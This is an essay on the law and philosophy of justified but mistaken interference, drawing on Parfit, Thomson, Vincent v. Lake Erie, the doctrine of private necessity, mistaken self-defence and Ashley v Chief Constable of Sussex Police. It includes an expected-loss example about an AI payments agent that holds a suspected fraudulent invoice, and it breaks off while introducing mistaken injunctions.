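# Compensation and Apology After Justified but Mistaken Interference

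## What is a justified but mistaken interference?

A justified but mistaken interference occurs when one person damages another's property, uses force on their body or blocks their plans in order to prevent a serious harm. The person acts on good evidence, but there was no harm to prevent. For example, a neighbour smells gas, gets no answer at the door and breaks it down, but the smell came from a drain. Or a health officer detains a traveller who tested positive for a dangerous infection, but the test was wrong. The neighbour and the officer did what a careful person would have done, but the householder still needs a new door and the traveller has lost a week.

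Tort law, the part of civil law under which courts award damages for harm, has long dealt with people who damage property in an emergency. Moral philosophers have approached the subject through rights and self-defence, mostly using invented cases because these let them specify exactly what each party knew. Cases in both fields involve an intervener (the person, institution or AI system that interferes to prevent a harm) and a harmed party (the innocent person who bears the loss).

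An intervener intentionally does the thing that causes the loss, in order to stop something worse. *Defensive Liability Without Culpability* (Bazargan 2016) adapts a case from the philosopher Jeff McMahan in which a careful driver in a well-maintained car hits black ice on the way to the cinema and kills a pedestrian. This harm is blameless, but it is not an interference, because the driver was not trying to protect anybody.

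### Right on the facts, right on the evidence

A host spoons sugar into a guest's tea because the guest asked for it. Neither knows that the sugar contains an undetectable poison that will kill the guest. Bruno (2025), in *Perspectivism and Rights*, uses the case to ask what the host ought to do. It is easy to think both that serving the sugar was a terrible thing to do and that any considerate host would have done it.

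Derek Parfit, in the first volume of *On What Matters* (2011), handled such cases by distinguishing several senses of "wrong", each defined in terms of the ordinary one. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense for someone who knew every morally relevant fact. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense were the beliefs best supported by the available evidence true. Similarly, an act has fact-relative justification if it would be right for someone who knew those facts, and evidence-relative justification if it would be right were those beliefs true. Like every justified but mistaken interference, serving the sugar had evidence-relative justification but not fact-relative justification.

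Parfit also recognised a belief-relative sense, which depends on what the agent actually believes, even if the evidence points elsewhere. In The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, someone selfishly snatches a baby's candy, which happens to be poisoned. The act is bad given the agent's beliefs, but it saves the baby's life. Someone else kindly leaves the baby its candy after failing to take in a label that warns of poison. The kind person's beliefs were innocent, but the label gave evidence of the danger. Similarly, an intervener who sincerely panics against the evidence has no evidence-relative justification.

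The essay also questions whether "wrong" has all these senses. Perhaps it has one, and we ask either whether an act was wrong given the facts or whether it was wrong given only what the agent knew. But "given only" is hard to define, because whether one fact makes an act wrong always depends on other facts, and the essay leaves the question unsettled. The answer doesn't affect the account of interveners, since on either view the host acted rightly given the evidence and wrongly given the facts.

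### Justification, excuse and blame

Justifying an act means showing that it was right, or at least permissible, whereas excusing it means conceding that it was wrong but showing that the agent is not to blame, for instance because of duress or ignorance that was nobody's fault. The two defences are easy to confuse because both clear the agent of blame.

Bruno sets out two views on whether the host acted wrongly. Objectivists hold that what people ought to do depends on all the facts, known or not, so the host acted wrongly but has a complete excuse. Perspectivists hold that only facts within the agent's reach can count, so the host acted permissibly and needs no excuse.

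In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, McMahan (2005) illustrates the same split with a villain who aims a gun at you and starts to squeeze the trigger. You both reasonably believe the gun is loaded, but it is empty, and you shoot first, killing him. On an objective account, you were fully excused but not justified, because he posed no threat. On a subjective account, your reasonable belief justified the killing. McMahan finds the subjective account odd, because shooting would plainly have been unjustified if you had known the gun was empty, and it is unclear how not knowing could justify it. The perspectivist's best reply is that people have to use the information they have to decide what to do, and "act on the facts" doesn't help someone who cannot know them.

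Re'em Segev, in a 2012 article that Barbara Levenbook reviewed for the legal journal Jotwell, thinks the two sides are answering different questions. One is what morality ideally requires, and the other is what to do under uncertainty. A nurse should urge a patient to drink from a cup if it holds medicine and should not if it holds poison, but this does not help a nurse who cannot tell which it holds. The word "justified" can be used to answer either question. Separating them seems right, at least as a way of keeping the argument tidy. Parfit's vocabulary also lets an objectivist and a perspectivist both accept the description "justified on the evidence, not on the facts" and still disagree about whether the agent needs an excuse.

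Blame is a separate matter because it applies to the agent, not the act. Bazargan imagines a dying patient and a herb with an even chance of curing her or killing her in agony. All things considered, it makes sense to give it to her. A druggist who does so hoping it will kill her in agony is to blame, even though the act was justified on the evidence.

Spafford (2025), in *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism*, offers a working test for how much an intervener must find out before acting. An agent acts blamelessly if the act looks permissible both on the evidence the agent has and on the evidence the agent should have gathered. In one of Spafford's cases, a computer glitch sends an email from an owner's account, giving someone permission to do something that turns out to cause the owner a serious loss. The recipient could have phoned to check, but failing to do so was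 not negligent because nothing about the message was suspicious. Spafford leaves open exactly what evidence people should gather, which is sensible in a general test, though in real disputes this will often be what the parties disagree about.

### Infringing a right and violating it

An act can be permissible and still go against somebody's right. The standard terms for this come from Judith Jarvis Thomson. In *Self-Defense and Rights* (1976), she imagines that a child will die without protein, and the only protein available is a steak in your locked freezer. You are away and can't be reached. Thomson may break in and take the steak, but she must afterwards pay for it and for the damage. She takes this as evidence that you had a right that people not break into your freezer, since it is hard to see why she would owe you anything if you had no such right.

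For Thomson, to infringe a right is to do what the other person has a right that you not do, and to violate it is to infringe it wrongly. Every violation is therefore also an infringement, but taking the steak is only an infringement. (McMahan reserves "infringe" for the justified cases, which is a difference of wording.) Thomson takes it as plain that she must pay for the steak and infers that taking it infringed a right. Anyone who argues from the right to the debt needs some further reason.

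Mistakes make the distinction harder to apply. Thomson's definition of a violation depends on "acting wrongly", a phrase that is ambiguous in the same way as the poisoned sugar case. Someone who harms an innocent person by a reasonable mistake has violated a right if we judge the act by the facts, but has only infringed it if we judge by the evidence. Bruno argues for extending "infringement" to cover these cases. Both sides can use the term "blameless infringement" for acting against someone's right when the evidence, properly gathered, indicated that the act was permissible. Philosophers disagree about whether a blameless infringement also wrongs the person it harms.

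### Three cases

The best-known example of a justified infringement involves no mistake. *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (Feinberg, 1977) describes a backpacker who is caught in an unforeseen blizzard in the mountains and finds a cabin locked and boarded up for the winter. The hiker smashes a window, shelters inside for three days, eats the owner's food and burns the owner's furniture. The danger was real, so the break-in was right on the facts as well as on the evidence. Feinberg thinks almost everyone would agree that the hiker owes the owner for the window, the food and the furniture, for the same reason that one must repay a debt. Similarly, the 1910 American decision in *Vincent v. Lake Erie* made a shipowner pay for damage to a dock in a storm.

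In the mistaken resident case, the danger is not real. Bazargan's version, loosely based on one by Michael Otsuka, has a serial killer loose in a small town. The killer has an identical twin, but nobody knows this, not even the twin. One night the twin's car will not start, and she knocks at a random house only to ask for help. The resident, who has heard about the killer, answers the door armed, sees what appears to be the killer and immediately shoots. The case stipulates that the resident reasonably believed the shot to be necessary and proportionate, so the resident is not to blame. In a variant that Spafford uses, the twin is only knocked unconscious and is left with heavy losses. This variant is more useful for thinking about compensation because the twin survives to receive it.

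In the payment case, only money is at stake. An AI agent handles payments for a manufacturer. A $200,000 invoice falls due, and the agent's evidence makes it 90% likely that the invoice is fraudulent. The agent has made the checks that a careful payments clerk would make. It declines to pay and tells the manufacturer so. But the invoice is genuine, and the delay costs the supplier $30,000.

Assume that money sent to a fraudster is gone for good and that holding back a fraudulent payment costs nothing. The losses then look like this:

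| | Invoice fraudulent (90%) | Invoice genuine (10%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the payment | $200,000 | $0 | $180,000 |
| Hold the payment | $0 | $30,000 | $3,000 |

An expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Sending the money has an expected loss of 0.9 × $200,000, or $180,000, while holding it has an expected loss of 0.1 × $30,000, or $3,000. With these stakes, holding is the better choice whenever the chance of fraud is above about 13%, the point at which the two expected losses are equal.

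That threshold also shows why evidence-relative justification has to depend on probabilities, not just on which possibility is most likely. Suppose the chance of fraud were only 20%. The invoice would then probably be genuine, and paying a genuine invoice would be right. But the expected loss would be $40,000 from paying and only $24,000 from holding, so the agent should still hold.

None of this restores the $30,000 the supplier lost. The $3,000 is an average over possible outcomes, and no one in the case loses that amount. Over a hundred payments like this one, an agent that held them all would prevent $18 million in fraud and cost ten honest suppliers a total of $300,000. Better judgement would not have spared those ten, because when a 90% estimate of fraud is perfectly accurate, one payment in ten is still legitimate. The calculation also combines losses to different parties, since the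 manufacturer would have borne the loss from fraud, while the supplier bore the loss from the delay.

### What an intervener might owe

The least that might be owed afterwards is an explanation. In a case of Bruno's, Sam reads a flatmate's diary without permission because the flatmate's twin sister is badly hurt and the diary will show the blood group the twins share. Sam was right to look, but Bruno thinks Sam still owes the flatmate a lengthy explanation, and perhaps even an apology. In the payment case, an explanation is also useful, because a supplier who learns why the money has stopped can send whatever proof is needed to release it.

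Reversal means undoing the interference as far as possible. The manufacturer can release the $200,000 once the invoice checks out, but the resident can undo nothing. Even a complete reversal may leave a loss, such as the supplier's $30,000. Compensation is a payment to cover what reversal cannot restore. Bruno imagines someone who breaks into a cabin they innocently believe they have just bought, because pranksters have switched the signs. Bruno says that once the truth comes out, this person owes the owner an explanation and plausibly compensation for the damage.

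It is harder to say whether an apology is owed. Feinberg expects the hiker to thank the cabin's owner and express regret for the damage, neither of which is an admission of fault. Bruno ties apology mainly to disrespect and compensation to the damage itself, so a person might owe compensation without owing an apology. It is not obvious what the resident should say to the twin's family, or what an apology for the held payment would amount to and who would give it.

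We therefore need to settle which of these the harmed party has a right to and which would merely be decent to offer. We also need to settle who must provide them, which could be the person who acted or someone else. In the payment case, the manufacturer, the company that provided the AI agent, or an insurer could have to pay the $30,000. If nobody pays it, the supplier bears the loss.

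## Why did the shipowner in Vincent v. Lake Erie have to pay?

On 27 November 1905 the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading cargo at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when a storm blew in from the northeast. By the time the crew finished, at about ten at night, the wind had reached fifty miles an hour and was still rising. The ship signalled for a tug, but none could come in the storm, so the crew stayed at the dock. Whenever a line chafed or parted they replaced it, sometimes with a larger one. The wind and waves kept lifting the ship and throwing it against the dock, and a jury put the damage to the dock at $500.

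The dock's owners accused the crew of negligence for mooring at an exposed part of the dock and for staying there as the storm grew. O'Brien, writing for the majority of the Supreme Court of Minnesota in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co* (1910), rejected this. One witness had testified that the crew could have hauled the ship into a slip, and that at worst it would have run aground on soft mud. But the witness had not been in Duluth that night, and O'Brien thought that people caught in a storm need show only ordinary prudence, not "the highest human intelligence". The crew had shown good seamanship, but the shipowner still had to pay the $500.

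O'Brien held the shipowner liable because the crew used the lines to hold the ship against the dock "deliberately and by their direct efforts", which saved the ship but damaged the dock. The shipowner would have owed nothing if the storm had thrown a disabled ship against the dock, or if the lines had snapped without negligence and the ship had drifted into another dock. O'Brien compared the crew's actions to taking a valuable cable lying on the dock and using it to moor the ship. Even if the crew were justified in taking the cable, its owner could still claim its value.

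Judge Lewis, joined by Judge Jaggard, dissented. Lewis thought the damage was an inevitable accident. He pointed out that, on the majority's reasoning, the shipowner would have owed nothing if the first ropes had held, or if the master had used the strongest cables from the start. He saw no reason why changing a rope in the middle of a storm should create a debt. He also thought that anyone who builds a dock on navigable water and contracts to moor ships there takes the risk that a ship trapped by a storm will damage the dock.

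Lewis's point about the ropes is a good one, because a ship tied up with heavy cable at noon does the same damage as a ship whose crew switch to heavy cable at midnight. O'Brien might have replied that the shipowner had to pay because the crew decided to stay, and that the new ropes were only evidence of that decision. That would have been a better ground, but it would also have made the shipowner liable in the cases where Lewis thought the majority had conceded that nothing was due.

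### The right to moor and the duty to pay

Two years earlier, in *Ploof v. Putnam* (1908), a Vermont court considered whether a dock owner could turn away a boat in danger. According to the complaint, a man was sailing a loaded sloop on Lake Champlain with his wife and two children when a sudden storm endangered them. He tied up at a private dock on an island, but the island owner's servant untied the sloop. The storm drove it ashore, destroying the boat and injuring the family. The owner argued that these facts, even if true, gave the man no legal claim. The court disagreed, holding that necessity can justify an entry on land that would otherwise be a trespass, and that this applies "with special force to the preservation of human life".

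So the dock's owner had to let the sloop stay. In *Vincent*, O'Brien added that if the sloop had stayed and damaged the dock, its owner would have had to pay. Put together, the two decisions give the American doctrine of private necessity. A person may use or damage someone else's property to avert a greater harm to themselves or a few others, the owner may not stop them, and they usually have to pay for what they break. (Public necessity, where the danger is to the community, often carries no such duty.)

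Canadian judges found *Vincent* less persuasive. The *Sir John Crosbie* had delivered coal to a wharf at Harbour Grace, Newfoundland, when a gale began. The wind first pushed the ship away from the wharf, then shifted and drove the ship against it, causing damage that the parties agreed would cost $6,500 to repair. The trial judge found no negligence and dismissed the claim. When a law reporter published the decision, an editor added a note saying that a Minnesota court had decided a nearly identical case the other way. The wharf's lawyers, who had not thought of *Vincent*, then relied on it on appeal.

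The wharf owner lost in *Munn and Company Limited v. The Motor Vessel Sir John Crosbie*, where Jackett (1967) distinguished *Vincent* on the facts. The crew had put out extra lines while the wind was still blowing the ship off the wharf, and those lines had nothing to do with the damage. Nobody had renewed a line to keep the ship where it would do harm, as the crew in *Vincent* had. Jackett added, in a remark that was not part of the decision, that if the court had to choose, it was inclined to follow the *Vincent* dissent. English law goes further and treats private necessity as a complete defence. In one English case, a man burned heather on a neighbour's land to stop a fire from reaching land where his employer had shooting rights, and he owed nothing.

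Under section 904 of the German Civil Code, owners may not forbid an interference with their property if it is necessary to avoid a present danger and the threatened damage is disproportionately great compared with the damage to the owners. They may then demand compensation. This looks much like the rules of *Ploof* and *Vincent* combined, but with a stricter balance of harms. Christie (2006), in *The Unwarranted Conclusions Drawn From Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co*, reports one German commentator's view that the section would not let someone seize a stranger's raincoat to protect a suede coat from a sudden downpour.

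### Four explanations

If the crew did the right thing, it is not obvious why the shipowner should pay. Sussmann explains in *The Defence of Private Necessity and the Problem of Compensation* that English judges tended to assume that a lawful act cannot make anybody liable. Anyone who wants to defend *Vincent* has to show that it can.

Francis Bohlen, a Harvard law professor, tried to answer this question in 1926 with the idea of an "incomplete privilege". Under this privilege, the dock's owner may not untie the ship, and the captain owes nothing for a harmless visit, but the privilege does not cover "any material harm". This describes the rule accurately but does not fully explain it. The usual addition is that the dock owner's property right survives even when the emergency overrides it, as in Thomson's freezer case.

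Keating (2005), in *Property Right and Tortious Wrong in Vincent v. Lake Erie*, objects that the dock owner's right was a right to exclude, which private necessity extinguishes in an emergency. The owner in *Ploof* could not insist on it even for an hour. The nineteenth-century American writer Thomas Cooley had made a related complaint, that if an entry makes someone liable it must be unlawful, and if it is unlawful the owner may resist it.

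I think a defender of the surviving right can answer both by specifying which right survives. Ownership of a dock includes a right to keep ships away and a separate right that people not smash the dock. The storm suspends the first, which is why the dock owner may not untie the ship. It doesn't follow that the storm suspends the second.

 Necessity makes it permissible to act against that second right, but nothing in *Ploof* shows that the right is gone.

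Bohlen himself gave a different reason for making the captain pay. He argued that society wants the ship saved and cares only that the cost falls on the right person, "he whose interests are advanced by the act". This leads to the restitution account, which Ernest Weinrib has defended, as has Dennis Klimchuk in *Necessity and Restitution* (1999). Restitution is the part of private law that makes people give up gains they have no right to keep at another's expense. On this view, the shipowner pays for having benefited from the act, whether or not the crew were at fault. Sussmann recommended the account to Canadian courts for that reason. It has an old model in maritime law, where the owners of the ship and of the surviving cargo each contribute to the loss when a crew throws one merchant's cargo overboard to save the ship.

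It is hard to explain the amount of the debt by the shipowner's gain. Sussmann imagines someone who does $5,000 of damage to save property worth $15,000. A debt for the gain should be about $15,000, or $10,000 after costs, but everyone who thinks there is a debt thinks it is $5,000. A defender can limit the unjust gain to the cost that the shipowner imposed on someone else, but then the dock owner's loss, rather than the gain, explains the amount. Sussmann also doubts that the gain always goes only to the shipowner. Wharf owners make their living from ships that tie up, and in *Munn* the captain expected that trying to leave would probably damage the wharf too.

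For Keating, the wrong was saving the ship at the expense of the dock's owners and then not paying them. Staying was reasonable, but it would be unfair for the shipowner to take the benefit and leave the dock's owners with the bill, particularly since the risk of losing a ship in a storm had been mostly the shipowner's to begin with. Keating's position is attractive because it doesn't fault the crew, but it may be circular. If the wrong consists in failing to pay, there must already have been a duty to pay, and the wrong cannot have created it. Fairness alone must therefore justify the duty. Lewis would have replied that it was fair for the dock's owners to bear the loss, since they had gone into the business of mooring ships.

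In a 1959 article on conditional fault, Robert Keeton argued that some acts are acceptable only if the actor pays for the harm they do. A captain who stays at the dock is therefore at fault only if he refuses to pay. Simons (2018), in *Self-Defense, Necessity, and the Duty to Compensate, in Law and Morality*, thinks this helps make sense of a strict duty to compensate, one that does not depend on fault in the ordinary sense. In a 1974 case that Christie discusses, a Texas court reasoned similarly about a driver who had swerved onto someone's land to avoid an oncoming vehicle and done $270 of damage. The court said that any moral fault lay in the driver's "refusal to pay", not in the swerve.

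Keeton's idea of conditional fault, on which the act is permissible only if the actor pays for the damage, has trouble with people who can't pay. It seems to imply that if Feinberg's hiker is penniless and always will be, the hiker may not break into the cabin and ought to freeze, which hardly anyone believes. The condition might instead be a willingness to pay when one can, which fits O'Brien's remark that a starving man who takes food must pay for it "when he became able to do so". Even then, conditional fault doesn't explain why the permission depends on this condition. The reason has to come from something else, perhaps Keating's fairness or the owner's surviving right.

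### The case against making the shipowner pay

Stephen Sugarman, a Berkeley law professor, read nearly all of this literature and rejected its conclusion in an essay of about 150 pages. Rabin's 2021 survey of Sugarman's work quotes the two values behind the argument: people have a moral obligation to help others when rescue is fairly easy, and they should do so without expecting payment. On this view, an owner who later sends a bill is in effect admitting that they would not have wanted to give away what the other person needed.

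Sugarman gave a shorter version in an email discussion among private lawyers, preserved with a reply by Klar (2006) in *Innocent trespass*. If a driver has an unforeseeable seizure and hits a building, American law no longer makes the driver pay, because there was no fault. Sugarman asks what changes when the faultless person acts deliberately. Sugarman allows one exception, for a person who breaks into a pharmacy for life-saving medicine, because pharmacists are in the business of rescuing people for a fee.

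Klar replies that elected legislators, not judges, should decide whether to redistribute wealth. Klar would happily feed a stranded hiker for free, but does not want a judge to force cabin owners to do the same, least of all for a hiker with $300 boots and a BMW at the trailhead who never checked the weather. *Trolley Problems, Private Necessity, and the Duty to Rescue* (Heymann, 2023) raises the same worry about forced generosity, because private necessity makes the owner an unwilling rescuer, although the law does not normally require anyone to rescue a stranger. Payment makes this easier to accept, since the owner has then been forced to lend something rather than give it away, as Sugarman's rule would require.

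The best available answer to Sugarman's question about the seizure is that the captain chose to let the dock be damaged, while the driver had no opportunity to decide whose property would suffer.

Christie's objection is narrower and more legal. *Vincent* was a dispute about property damaged to save property, and Christie thinks philosophers such as Feinberg and Jules Coleman have drawn far too much from it. It is not a reliable guide to cases where damage is done to save a life, and the older authority on those cases points the other way. In *Mouse's Case* (1609), a passenger on a Thames barge threw another passenger's casket overboard in a storm, and the court held that if the ferryman had not overloaded the barge, everyone must bear their own loss. Munson cited the case with approval in *Ploof*. Christie also argues, on practical grounds, that a pilot forced to land should not have to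 choose between a flat field of expensive flower beds and a rocky field that is cheaper to ruin.

When only property is at stake, by contrast, Christie denies that there is any privilege to damage a stranger's goods. Suppose water is coming in through a crack in a wall. The owner of a Van Gogh could save it by stuffing a neighbour's 350-year-old family Bible into the crack, while the neighbour could save the Bible by covering it with the canvas. If each may sacrifice the other's property, the privilege goes to whoever acts first. Christie therefore treats *Vincent* as an ordinary case of intentional damage, for which the shipowner had to pay.

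This explains the result easily but fits the opinion badly. O'Brien went out of his way to find that the crew had behaved prudently, whereas Christie suggests that their conduct was at least negligent or reckless. The argument about saving lives is stronger, at least as an account of the precedents. Christie accepts that a person who saves a life this way may morally owe the owner something, anything from full payment to an expression of gratitude, depending on the circumstances and what each can afford.

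### The storm that never came

In *Vincent* the storm was real and the ship survived it, so the facts give support to every explanation of why the shipowner had to pay. In a variation on the case, a captain hears a well-founded forecast of a violent storm, and the only shelter within reach is a stranger's private dock. The captain ties up carefully, but the weight of the ship pulls out a mooring post, which costs $500 to replace. The storm then turns north, and the ship would have been safe where it was. We can assume for now that only the ship seemed to be in danger, not the crew.

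American law has a fairly clear answer, at least on paper. The Restatement (Second) of Torts is an influential summary of the common law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 197, which Sussmann quotes, people may enter another's land if this "is or reasonably appears to be necessary" to prevent serious harm. If they enter for their own benefit or a third person's, they must pay for any harm they do there, unless the owner wrongfully caused the danger. The captain was therefore allowed to tie up, because a storm reasonably appeared to be coming, but must pay for the post. Germany's section 904 is less clear because it refers to a "present danger" and has no wording about appearances. A German lawyer would first have to decide whether a good forecast of a storm that never arrives counts as a present danger.

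The surviving property right gives the same result as section 197. The stranger had a right that nobody pull out the mooring post, and the captain pulled it out. It doesn't matter whether the storm came. If anything, the stranger's claim is stronger than in *Vincent*, since on the facts nothing overrode it.

Restitution does much worse, because the captain saved nothing and so the shipowner did not profit from a saved ship. A defender might answer that the captain got protection against a risk. People who buy fire insurance pay for such protection even if the house never burns down. Suppose the forecast gave a 40% chance of a storm that would have done $15,000 of damage to the ship. Shelter was then worth 0.4 × $15,000, or $6,000, when the captain tied up.

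But the captain would have received the same protection if the mooring post had held, so this argument would require him to pay even then. That benefit might justify charging the usual price of a night's mooring, but it gives no particular reason to charge $500 for the post. More generally, a justified but mistaken interference by definition does not avert the harm it was meant to prevent, so a duty to pay for it cannot be based on the loss that the intervener escaped.

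Keating's account combines two principles. The first is that whoever profits from using the dock should pay for the damage, but with no storm there was no profit. The second is that it is wrong for one person to suffer at another's hands simply because this is to the other's advantage. This principle still applies to some extent, since the captain put the stranger's dock at risk for the sake of the ship, even though it turned out not to help. Keating could also argue that shipowners as a group gain from being allowed to use strangers' docks whenever the forecast is bad, and so should pay for the damage from false alarms too. This argument seems fair, but it relies on what captains in general gain rather than on what this captain gained.

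Conditional fault handles the change most easily. The captain had to decide before anyone could know what the storm would do, and from then on the ship was permitted to tie up on the condition that its owner pay for any damage. That condition doesn't depend on the later weather. A forced loan works in the same way. Someone who takes your ladder because they reasonably think a child is stuck on a roof should replace it if it breaks, even if there turns out to be no child.

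Some of the sceptics' arguments also fail when the ship was never in danger. Sugarman complained that owners who send bills begrudge a gift to someone in need, but here nobody was in need. The stranger can honestly say, "I would have given you the post to save your ship, and your ship was fine." Sugarman's other argument, that no one has justified liability without fault, still applies fully because the captain was careful. Lewis's argument from contract does not apply, since the stranger never agreed to moor ships. On Christie's view, the captain pays as a trespasser who never had a privilege to use the dock to save a ship.

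If the forecast had also put the crew's lives at risk, Christie's answer would be harder to predict. Under the rule in *Mouse's Case*, owners bear their own loss "for the safeguard and life of a man", but the forecast storm never came, so no life was in danger. Read strictly, the rule would require the captain to pay after a false alarm but not after a real storm, even though the decision to tie up was equally sound in both cases.

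## What does the law do when the danger was not real?

Under American law, the captain who ties up ahead of a storm that never comes owes $500 for the mooring post. Suppose the captain had instead seen a man running down the dock with what looked like a gun, shot him in the leg, and then learned the man was a dockhand carrying a drill. If the mistake was reasonable, the captain would probably owe the dockhand nothing.

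Private law has no general rule for reasonable mistakes. The American scholar Jeremiah Smith looked for one in 1917 and concluded that judges decided each group of cases for its own reasons of policy. *Mistake of Fact with Regard to Defences in Tort Law* (Forbes, 1970) quotes that conclusion and finds the Canadian cases just as scattered. The rules are easier to follow if we sort them by who bears the loss.

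### Rules that make the intervener pay

People who enter someone else's land or take someone else's goods by mistake generally have to pay, however reasonable the mistake. The English authority goes back to *Basely v. Clarkson* in 1680, where a man mowing his own grass strayed over the boundary and cut some of his neighbour's. Forbes thinks this rule rarely does injustice. A mistaken trespass on land usually costs only nominal damages, a token sum that marks the breach of a right. Without the rule, someone who takes goods by mistake would keep the benefit of them.

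Neither reason covers the best-known American case. Some men hunting wolves in Illinois killed a dog that looked much like one. The owner sued, a jury awarded $50, and the hunters appealed. In *George B. Ramson et al. v. Nathaniel Kitner* (1889), which law students know as *Ranson v. Kitner*, Conger upheld the award in a few lines. The hunters were "clearly liable for the damages caused by their mistake", even though they had acted in good faith. They had gained nothing from the dog, and $50 was a real loss to its owner. Conger did not consider whether a careful hunter would have made the same mistake, and under this rule it would not have mattered.

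The hunters were not defending themselves, so the case is only a rough guide to emergencies. But section 197 of the Restatement, which lets the captain tie up when there reasonably appears to be danger, also makes the captain pay for the damage.

Private citizens who arrest someone take a similar risk in English law and in many American states. In a case reported in 1914, the bookseller WH Smith had a bookstall manager named Walters arrested for stealing a book. The firm had good reason to suspect him, but he had not stolen it. WH Smith was liable for false imprisonment because a private person could make such an arrest only if somebody had committed the crime. The current English statute keeps this condition for arrests made after the suspected crime.

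*A Policeman, a Gun, and a Fatal Mistake* (Fordham, 2009) points out that a police officer who makes the same reasonable mistake is not liable. Most American states also protect shopkeepers who briefly detain a suspected shoplifter on reasonable grounds. So an officer, a shopkeeper and a passer-by could each stop the same innocent customer on the same evidence, and the customer might have a claim only against the passer-by.

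### Rules that leave the loss with the harmed party

Auguste Courvoisier lived above his jewellery shop in Denver. One night in June 1892, a group of men tried to break in. According to Quimbee's *Courvoisier v. Raymond*, a summary for law students, the men came upstairs and knocked loudly at the door of the room where his sister was asleep. Courvoisier fired his revolver to scare them, and they moved into the street. The noise brought an officer, Edwin Raymond, whom Courvoisier mistook for one of the gang and shot.

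The trial judge told the jury to find for Raymond if Raymond had not in fact been attacking Courvoisier. In 1896 the Supreme Court of Colorado held that this instruction was wrong, because the jury should also have considered whether Courvoisier reasonably believed that his life was in danger. If he did, he had a complete defence, and Raymond, who had come to restore order, would receive no damages for his wound. The court left it to a new trial to decide whether the belief was reasonable.

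This is now the usual American rule for self-defence, and a state could have both this rule and the rule about the dog. Forbes cites *Paxton v. Boyer*, an 1873 Illinois decision, to support the view that someone who injures a person by an honest and reasonable mistake should not be liable. The hunters had to pay for the dog in the same state in 1889.

American judges disagreed for longer about people who defend somebody else. When Forbes wrote, most courts held that a rescuer had no more right to use force than the person they were protecting, however things looked. In 1962 New York's highest court applied this rule to a man who had gone to help a youth struggling with two strangers, who turned out to be plain-clothes detectives making an arrest. That was a criminal case, but Forbes treats it as evidence of the same policy in tort. A minority of courts protected rescuers whose mistake was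 reasonable, and the Restatement (Second) adopts the minority position.

People who report a suspected danger to the authorities get even wider protection. Article 21 of the European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers people who report breaches of EU law in a wide range of fields. They incur no liability for the report, even if an investigation clears everyone, as long as they had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and that reporting it was necessary to reveal a breach. But the directive requires member states to penalise people who knowingly report false information, and to provide compensation for the damage they do.

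To receive certain federal child-protection grants, US states must give immunity to people who report suspected child abuse in good faith. Many of these people, such as teachers and doctors, are legally required to report and can be prosecuted if they don't. Suppose a doctor reports bruises that turn out to come from a rare bleeding disorder. The parents may have spent months under investigation and thousands of dollars on a lawyer, but they cannot make the doctor compensate them. Where a state requires only good faith, the immunity can even cover a sincere report that a more careful person would not have made.

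### What *Ashley* decided

In *Ashley v Chief Constable of Sussex Police* (2008), the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, had a chance to make defenders compensate people they harm in mistaken self-defence. Just after four in the morning on 15 January 1998, armed police forced their way into James Ashley's flat. The noise woke him, and he was standing naked and unarmed in his dark bedroom when Police Constable Christopher Sherwood came in with a finger on the trigger and, within seconds, shot him dead. *Police Shootings and the Role of Tort* (Palmer and Steele, 2008) summarises the police account, according to which Ashley had moved quickly towards the officers and raised one or both hands.

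At Sherwood's criminal trial, the judge directed the jury to acquit. Ashley's son and father sued the chief constable, who was legally responsible for Sherwood's actions. The chief constable admitted that negligent planning had led to the death and accepted liability for all the damage from the shooting. But the chief constable denied that the shooting was a battery, the civil wrong of using unlawful force on somebody, arguing that Sherwood had acted in self-defence.

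The judges had three possible tests for that defence:

1. The defender honestly believed that an attack was under way or imminent.
2. The defender believed this honestly and reasonably.
3. There really was an attack, or a real and imminent risk of one.

All five judges applied the second test. The chief constable had argued for the first, which English criminal courts use. Lord Scott replied that criminal and civil law serve different purposes. He thought a criminal court should not punish someone for an honest mistake, but a civil court has to balance two people's rights, and one person's unreasonable mistake should not override another's right not to suffer violence. In a civil case, the force must also be proportionate, and the defender has to prove the defence.

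This argument seems to apply to reasonable mistakes as well as unreasonable ones. Ashley had the same right not to be shot, whatever had led Sherwood to think him dangerous. Lord Scott apparently found this persuasive and would have favoured the third test. Fordham reports that Lord Rodger and Lord Neuberger left open the possibility of adopting it, while Lord Bingham and Lord Carswell did not want to change the law. Ashley's family had not pressed the point, so the House did not decide it. The New Law Journal's *Trespass to the person* (2008) therefore warned that even a reasonable belief might not be enough.

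The House also left open what may make a belief reasonable. Sherwood had been to a briefing before the raid, and Lord Neuberger thought a court should be able to take it into account even if someone had been negligent in what they told him. Otherwise, the law would come close to requiring the defender to be right. But he also saw that this could be unfair to a victim who had nothing to do with the briefing. Palmer and Steele note that it could also be awkward for the police, because the chief constable's lawyers might have to draw attention to how bad the briefing was in order to show that Sherwood's belief was reasonable.

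Fordham would allow the defence only if the victim's own acts caused the mistake, since the defender at least gets to decide whether to use force. Forbes had proposed much the same in 1970, arguing that victims should be compensated in nearly all cases unless they induced the mistake by a threatening word or movement. This exception is fair to someone who waves a toy gun at a stranger as a joke, but less fair to a man who throws up his hands because armed strangers have burst into his bedroom. Both movements cause a mistake, but only the joker is responsible for it, so the exception needs to depend on responsibility. The twin who knocks at the mistaken resident's door to ask for help would then clearly have a claim.

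The House also voted three to two to let the battery claim go to trial, although the family could expect no more money from it. Lord Rodger pointed out that a negligence claim compensates for harm, whereas a court can award nominal damages for battery simply because the defendant violated someone's right not to have force used on them. Lord Scott thought compensation could hardly vindicate that right if the defendant denied the assault and no court ever tried the question. The two dissenters were Lord Carswell, who thought civil courts exist to award compensation and not to hold public inquiries, and Lord Neuberger, who thought a trial would serve little purpose because the chief constable had already accepted liability and offered a full public apology.

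The majority seem right about this. The family had been promised money for the bad planning, but they still had no answer about whether Sherwood had been entitled to shoot.

### Paying for a mistaken injunction

The rule closest to a general duty to pay for reasonable mistakes comes from court procedure. Suppose a developer is digging foundations next to an old house. The householder's engineer reports that the digging will probably bring down the side wall, but a trial is months away. The householder can ask for an interim injunction, a temporary order that stops the digging until the trial.

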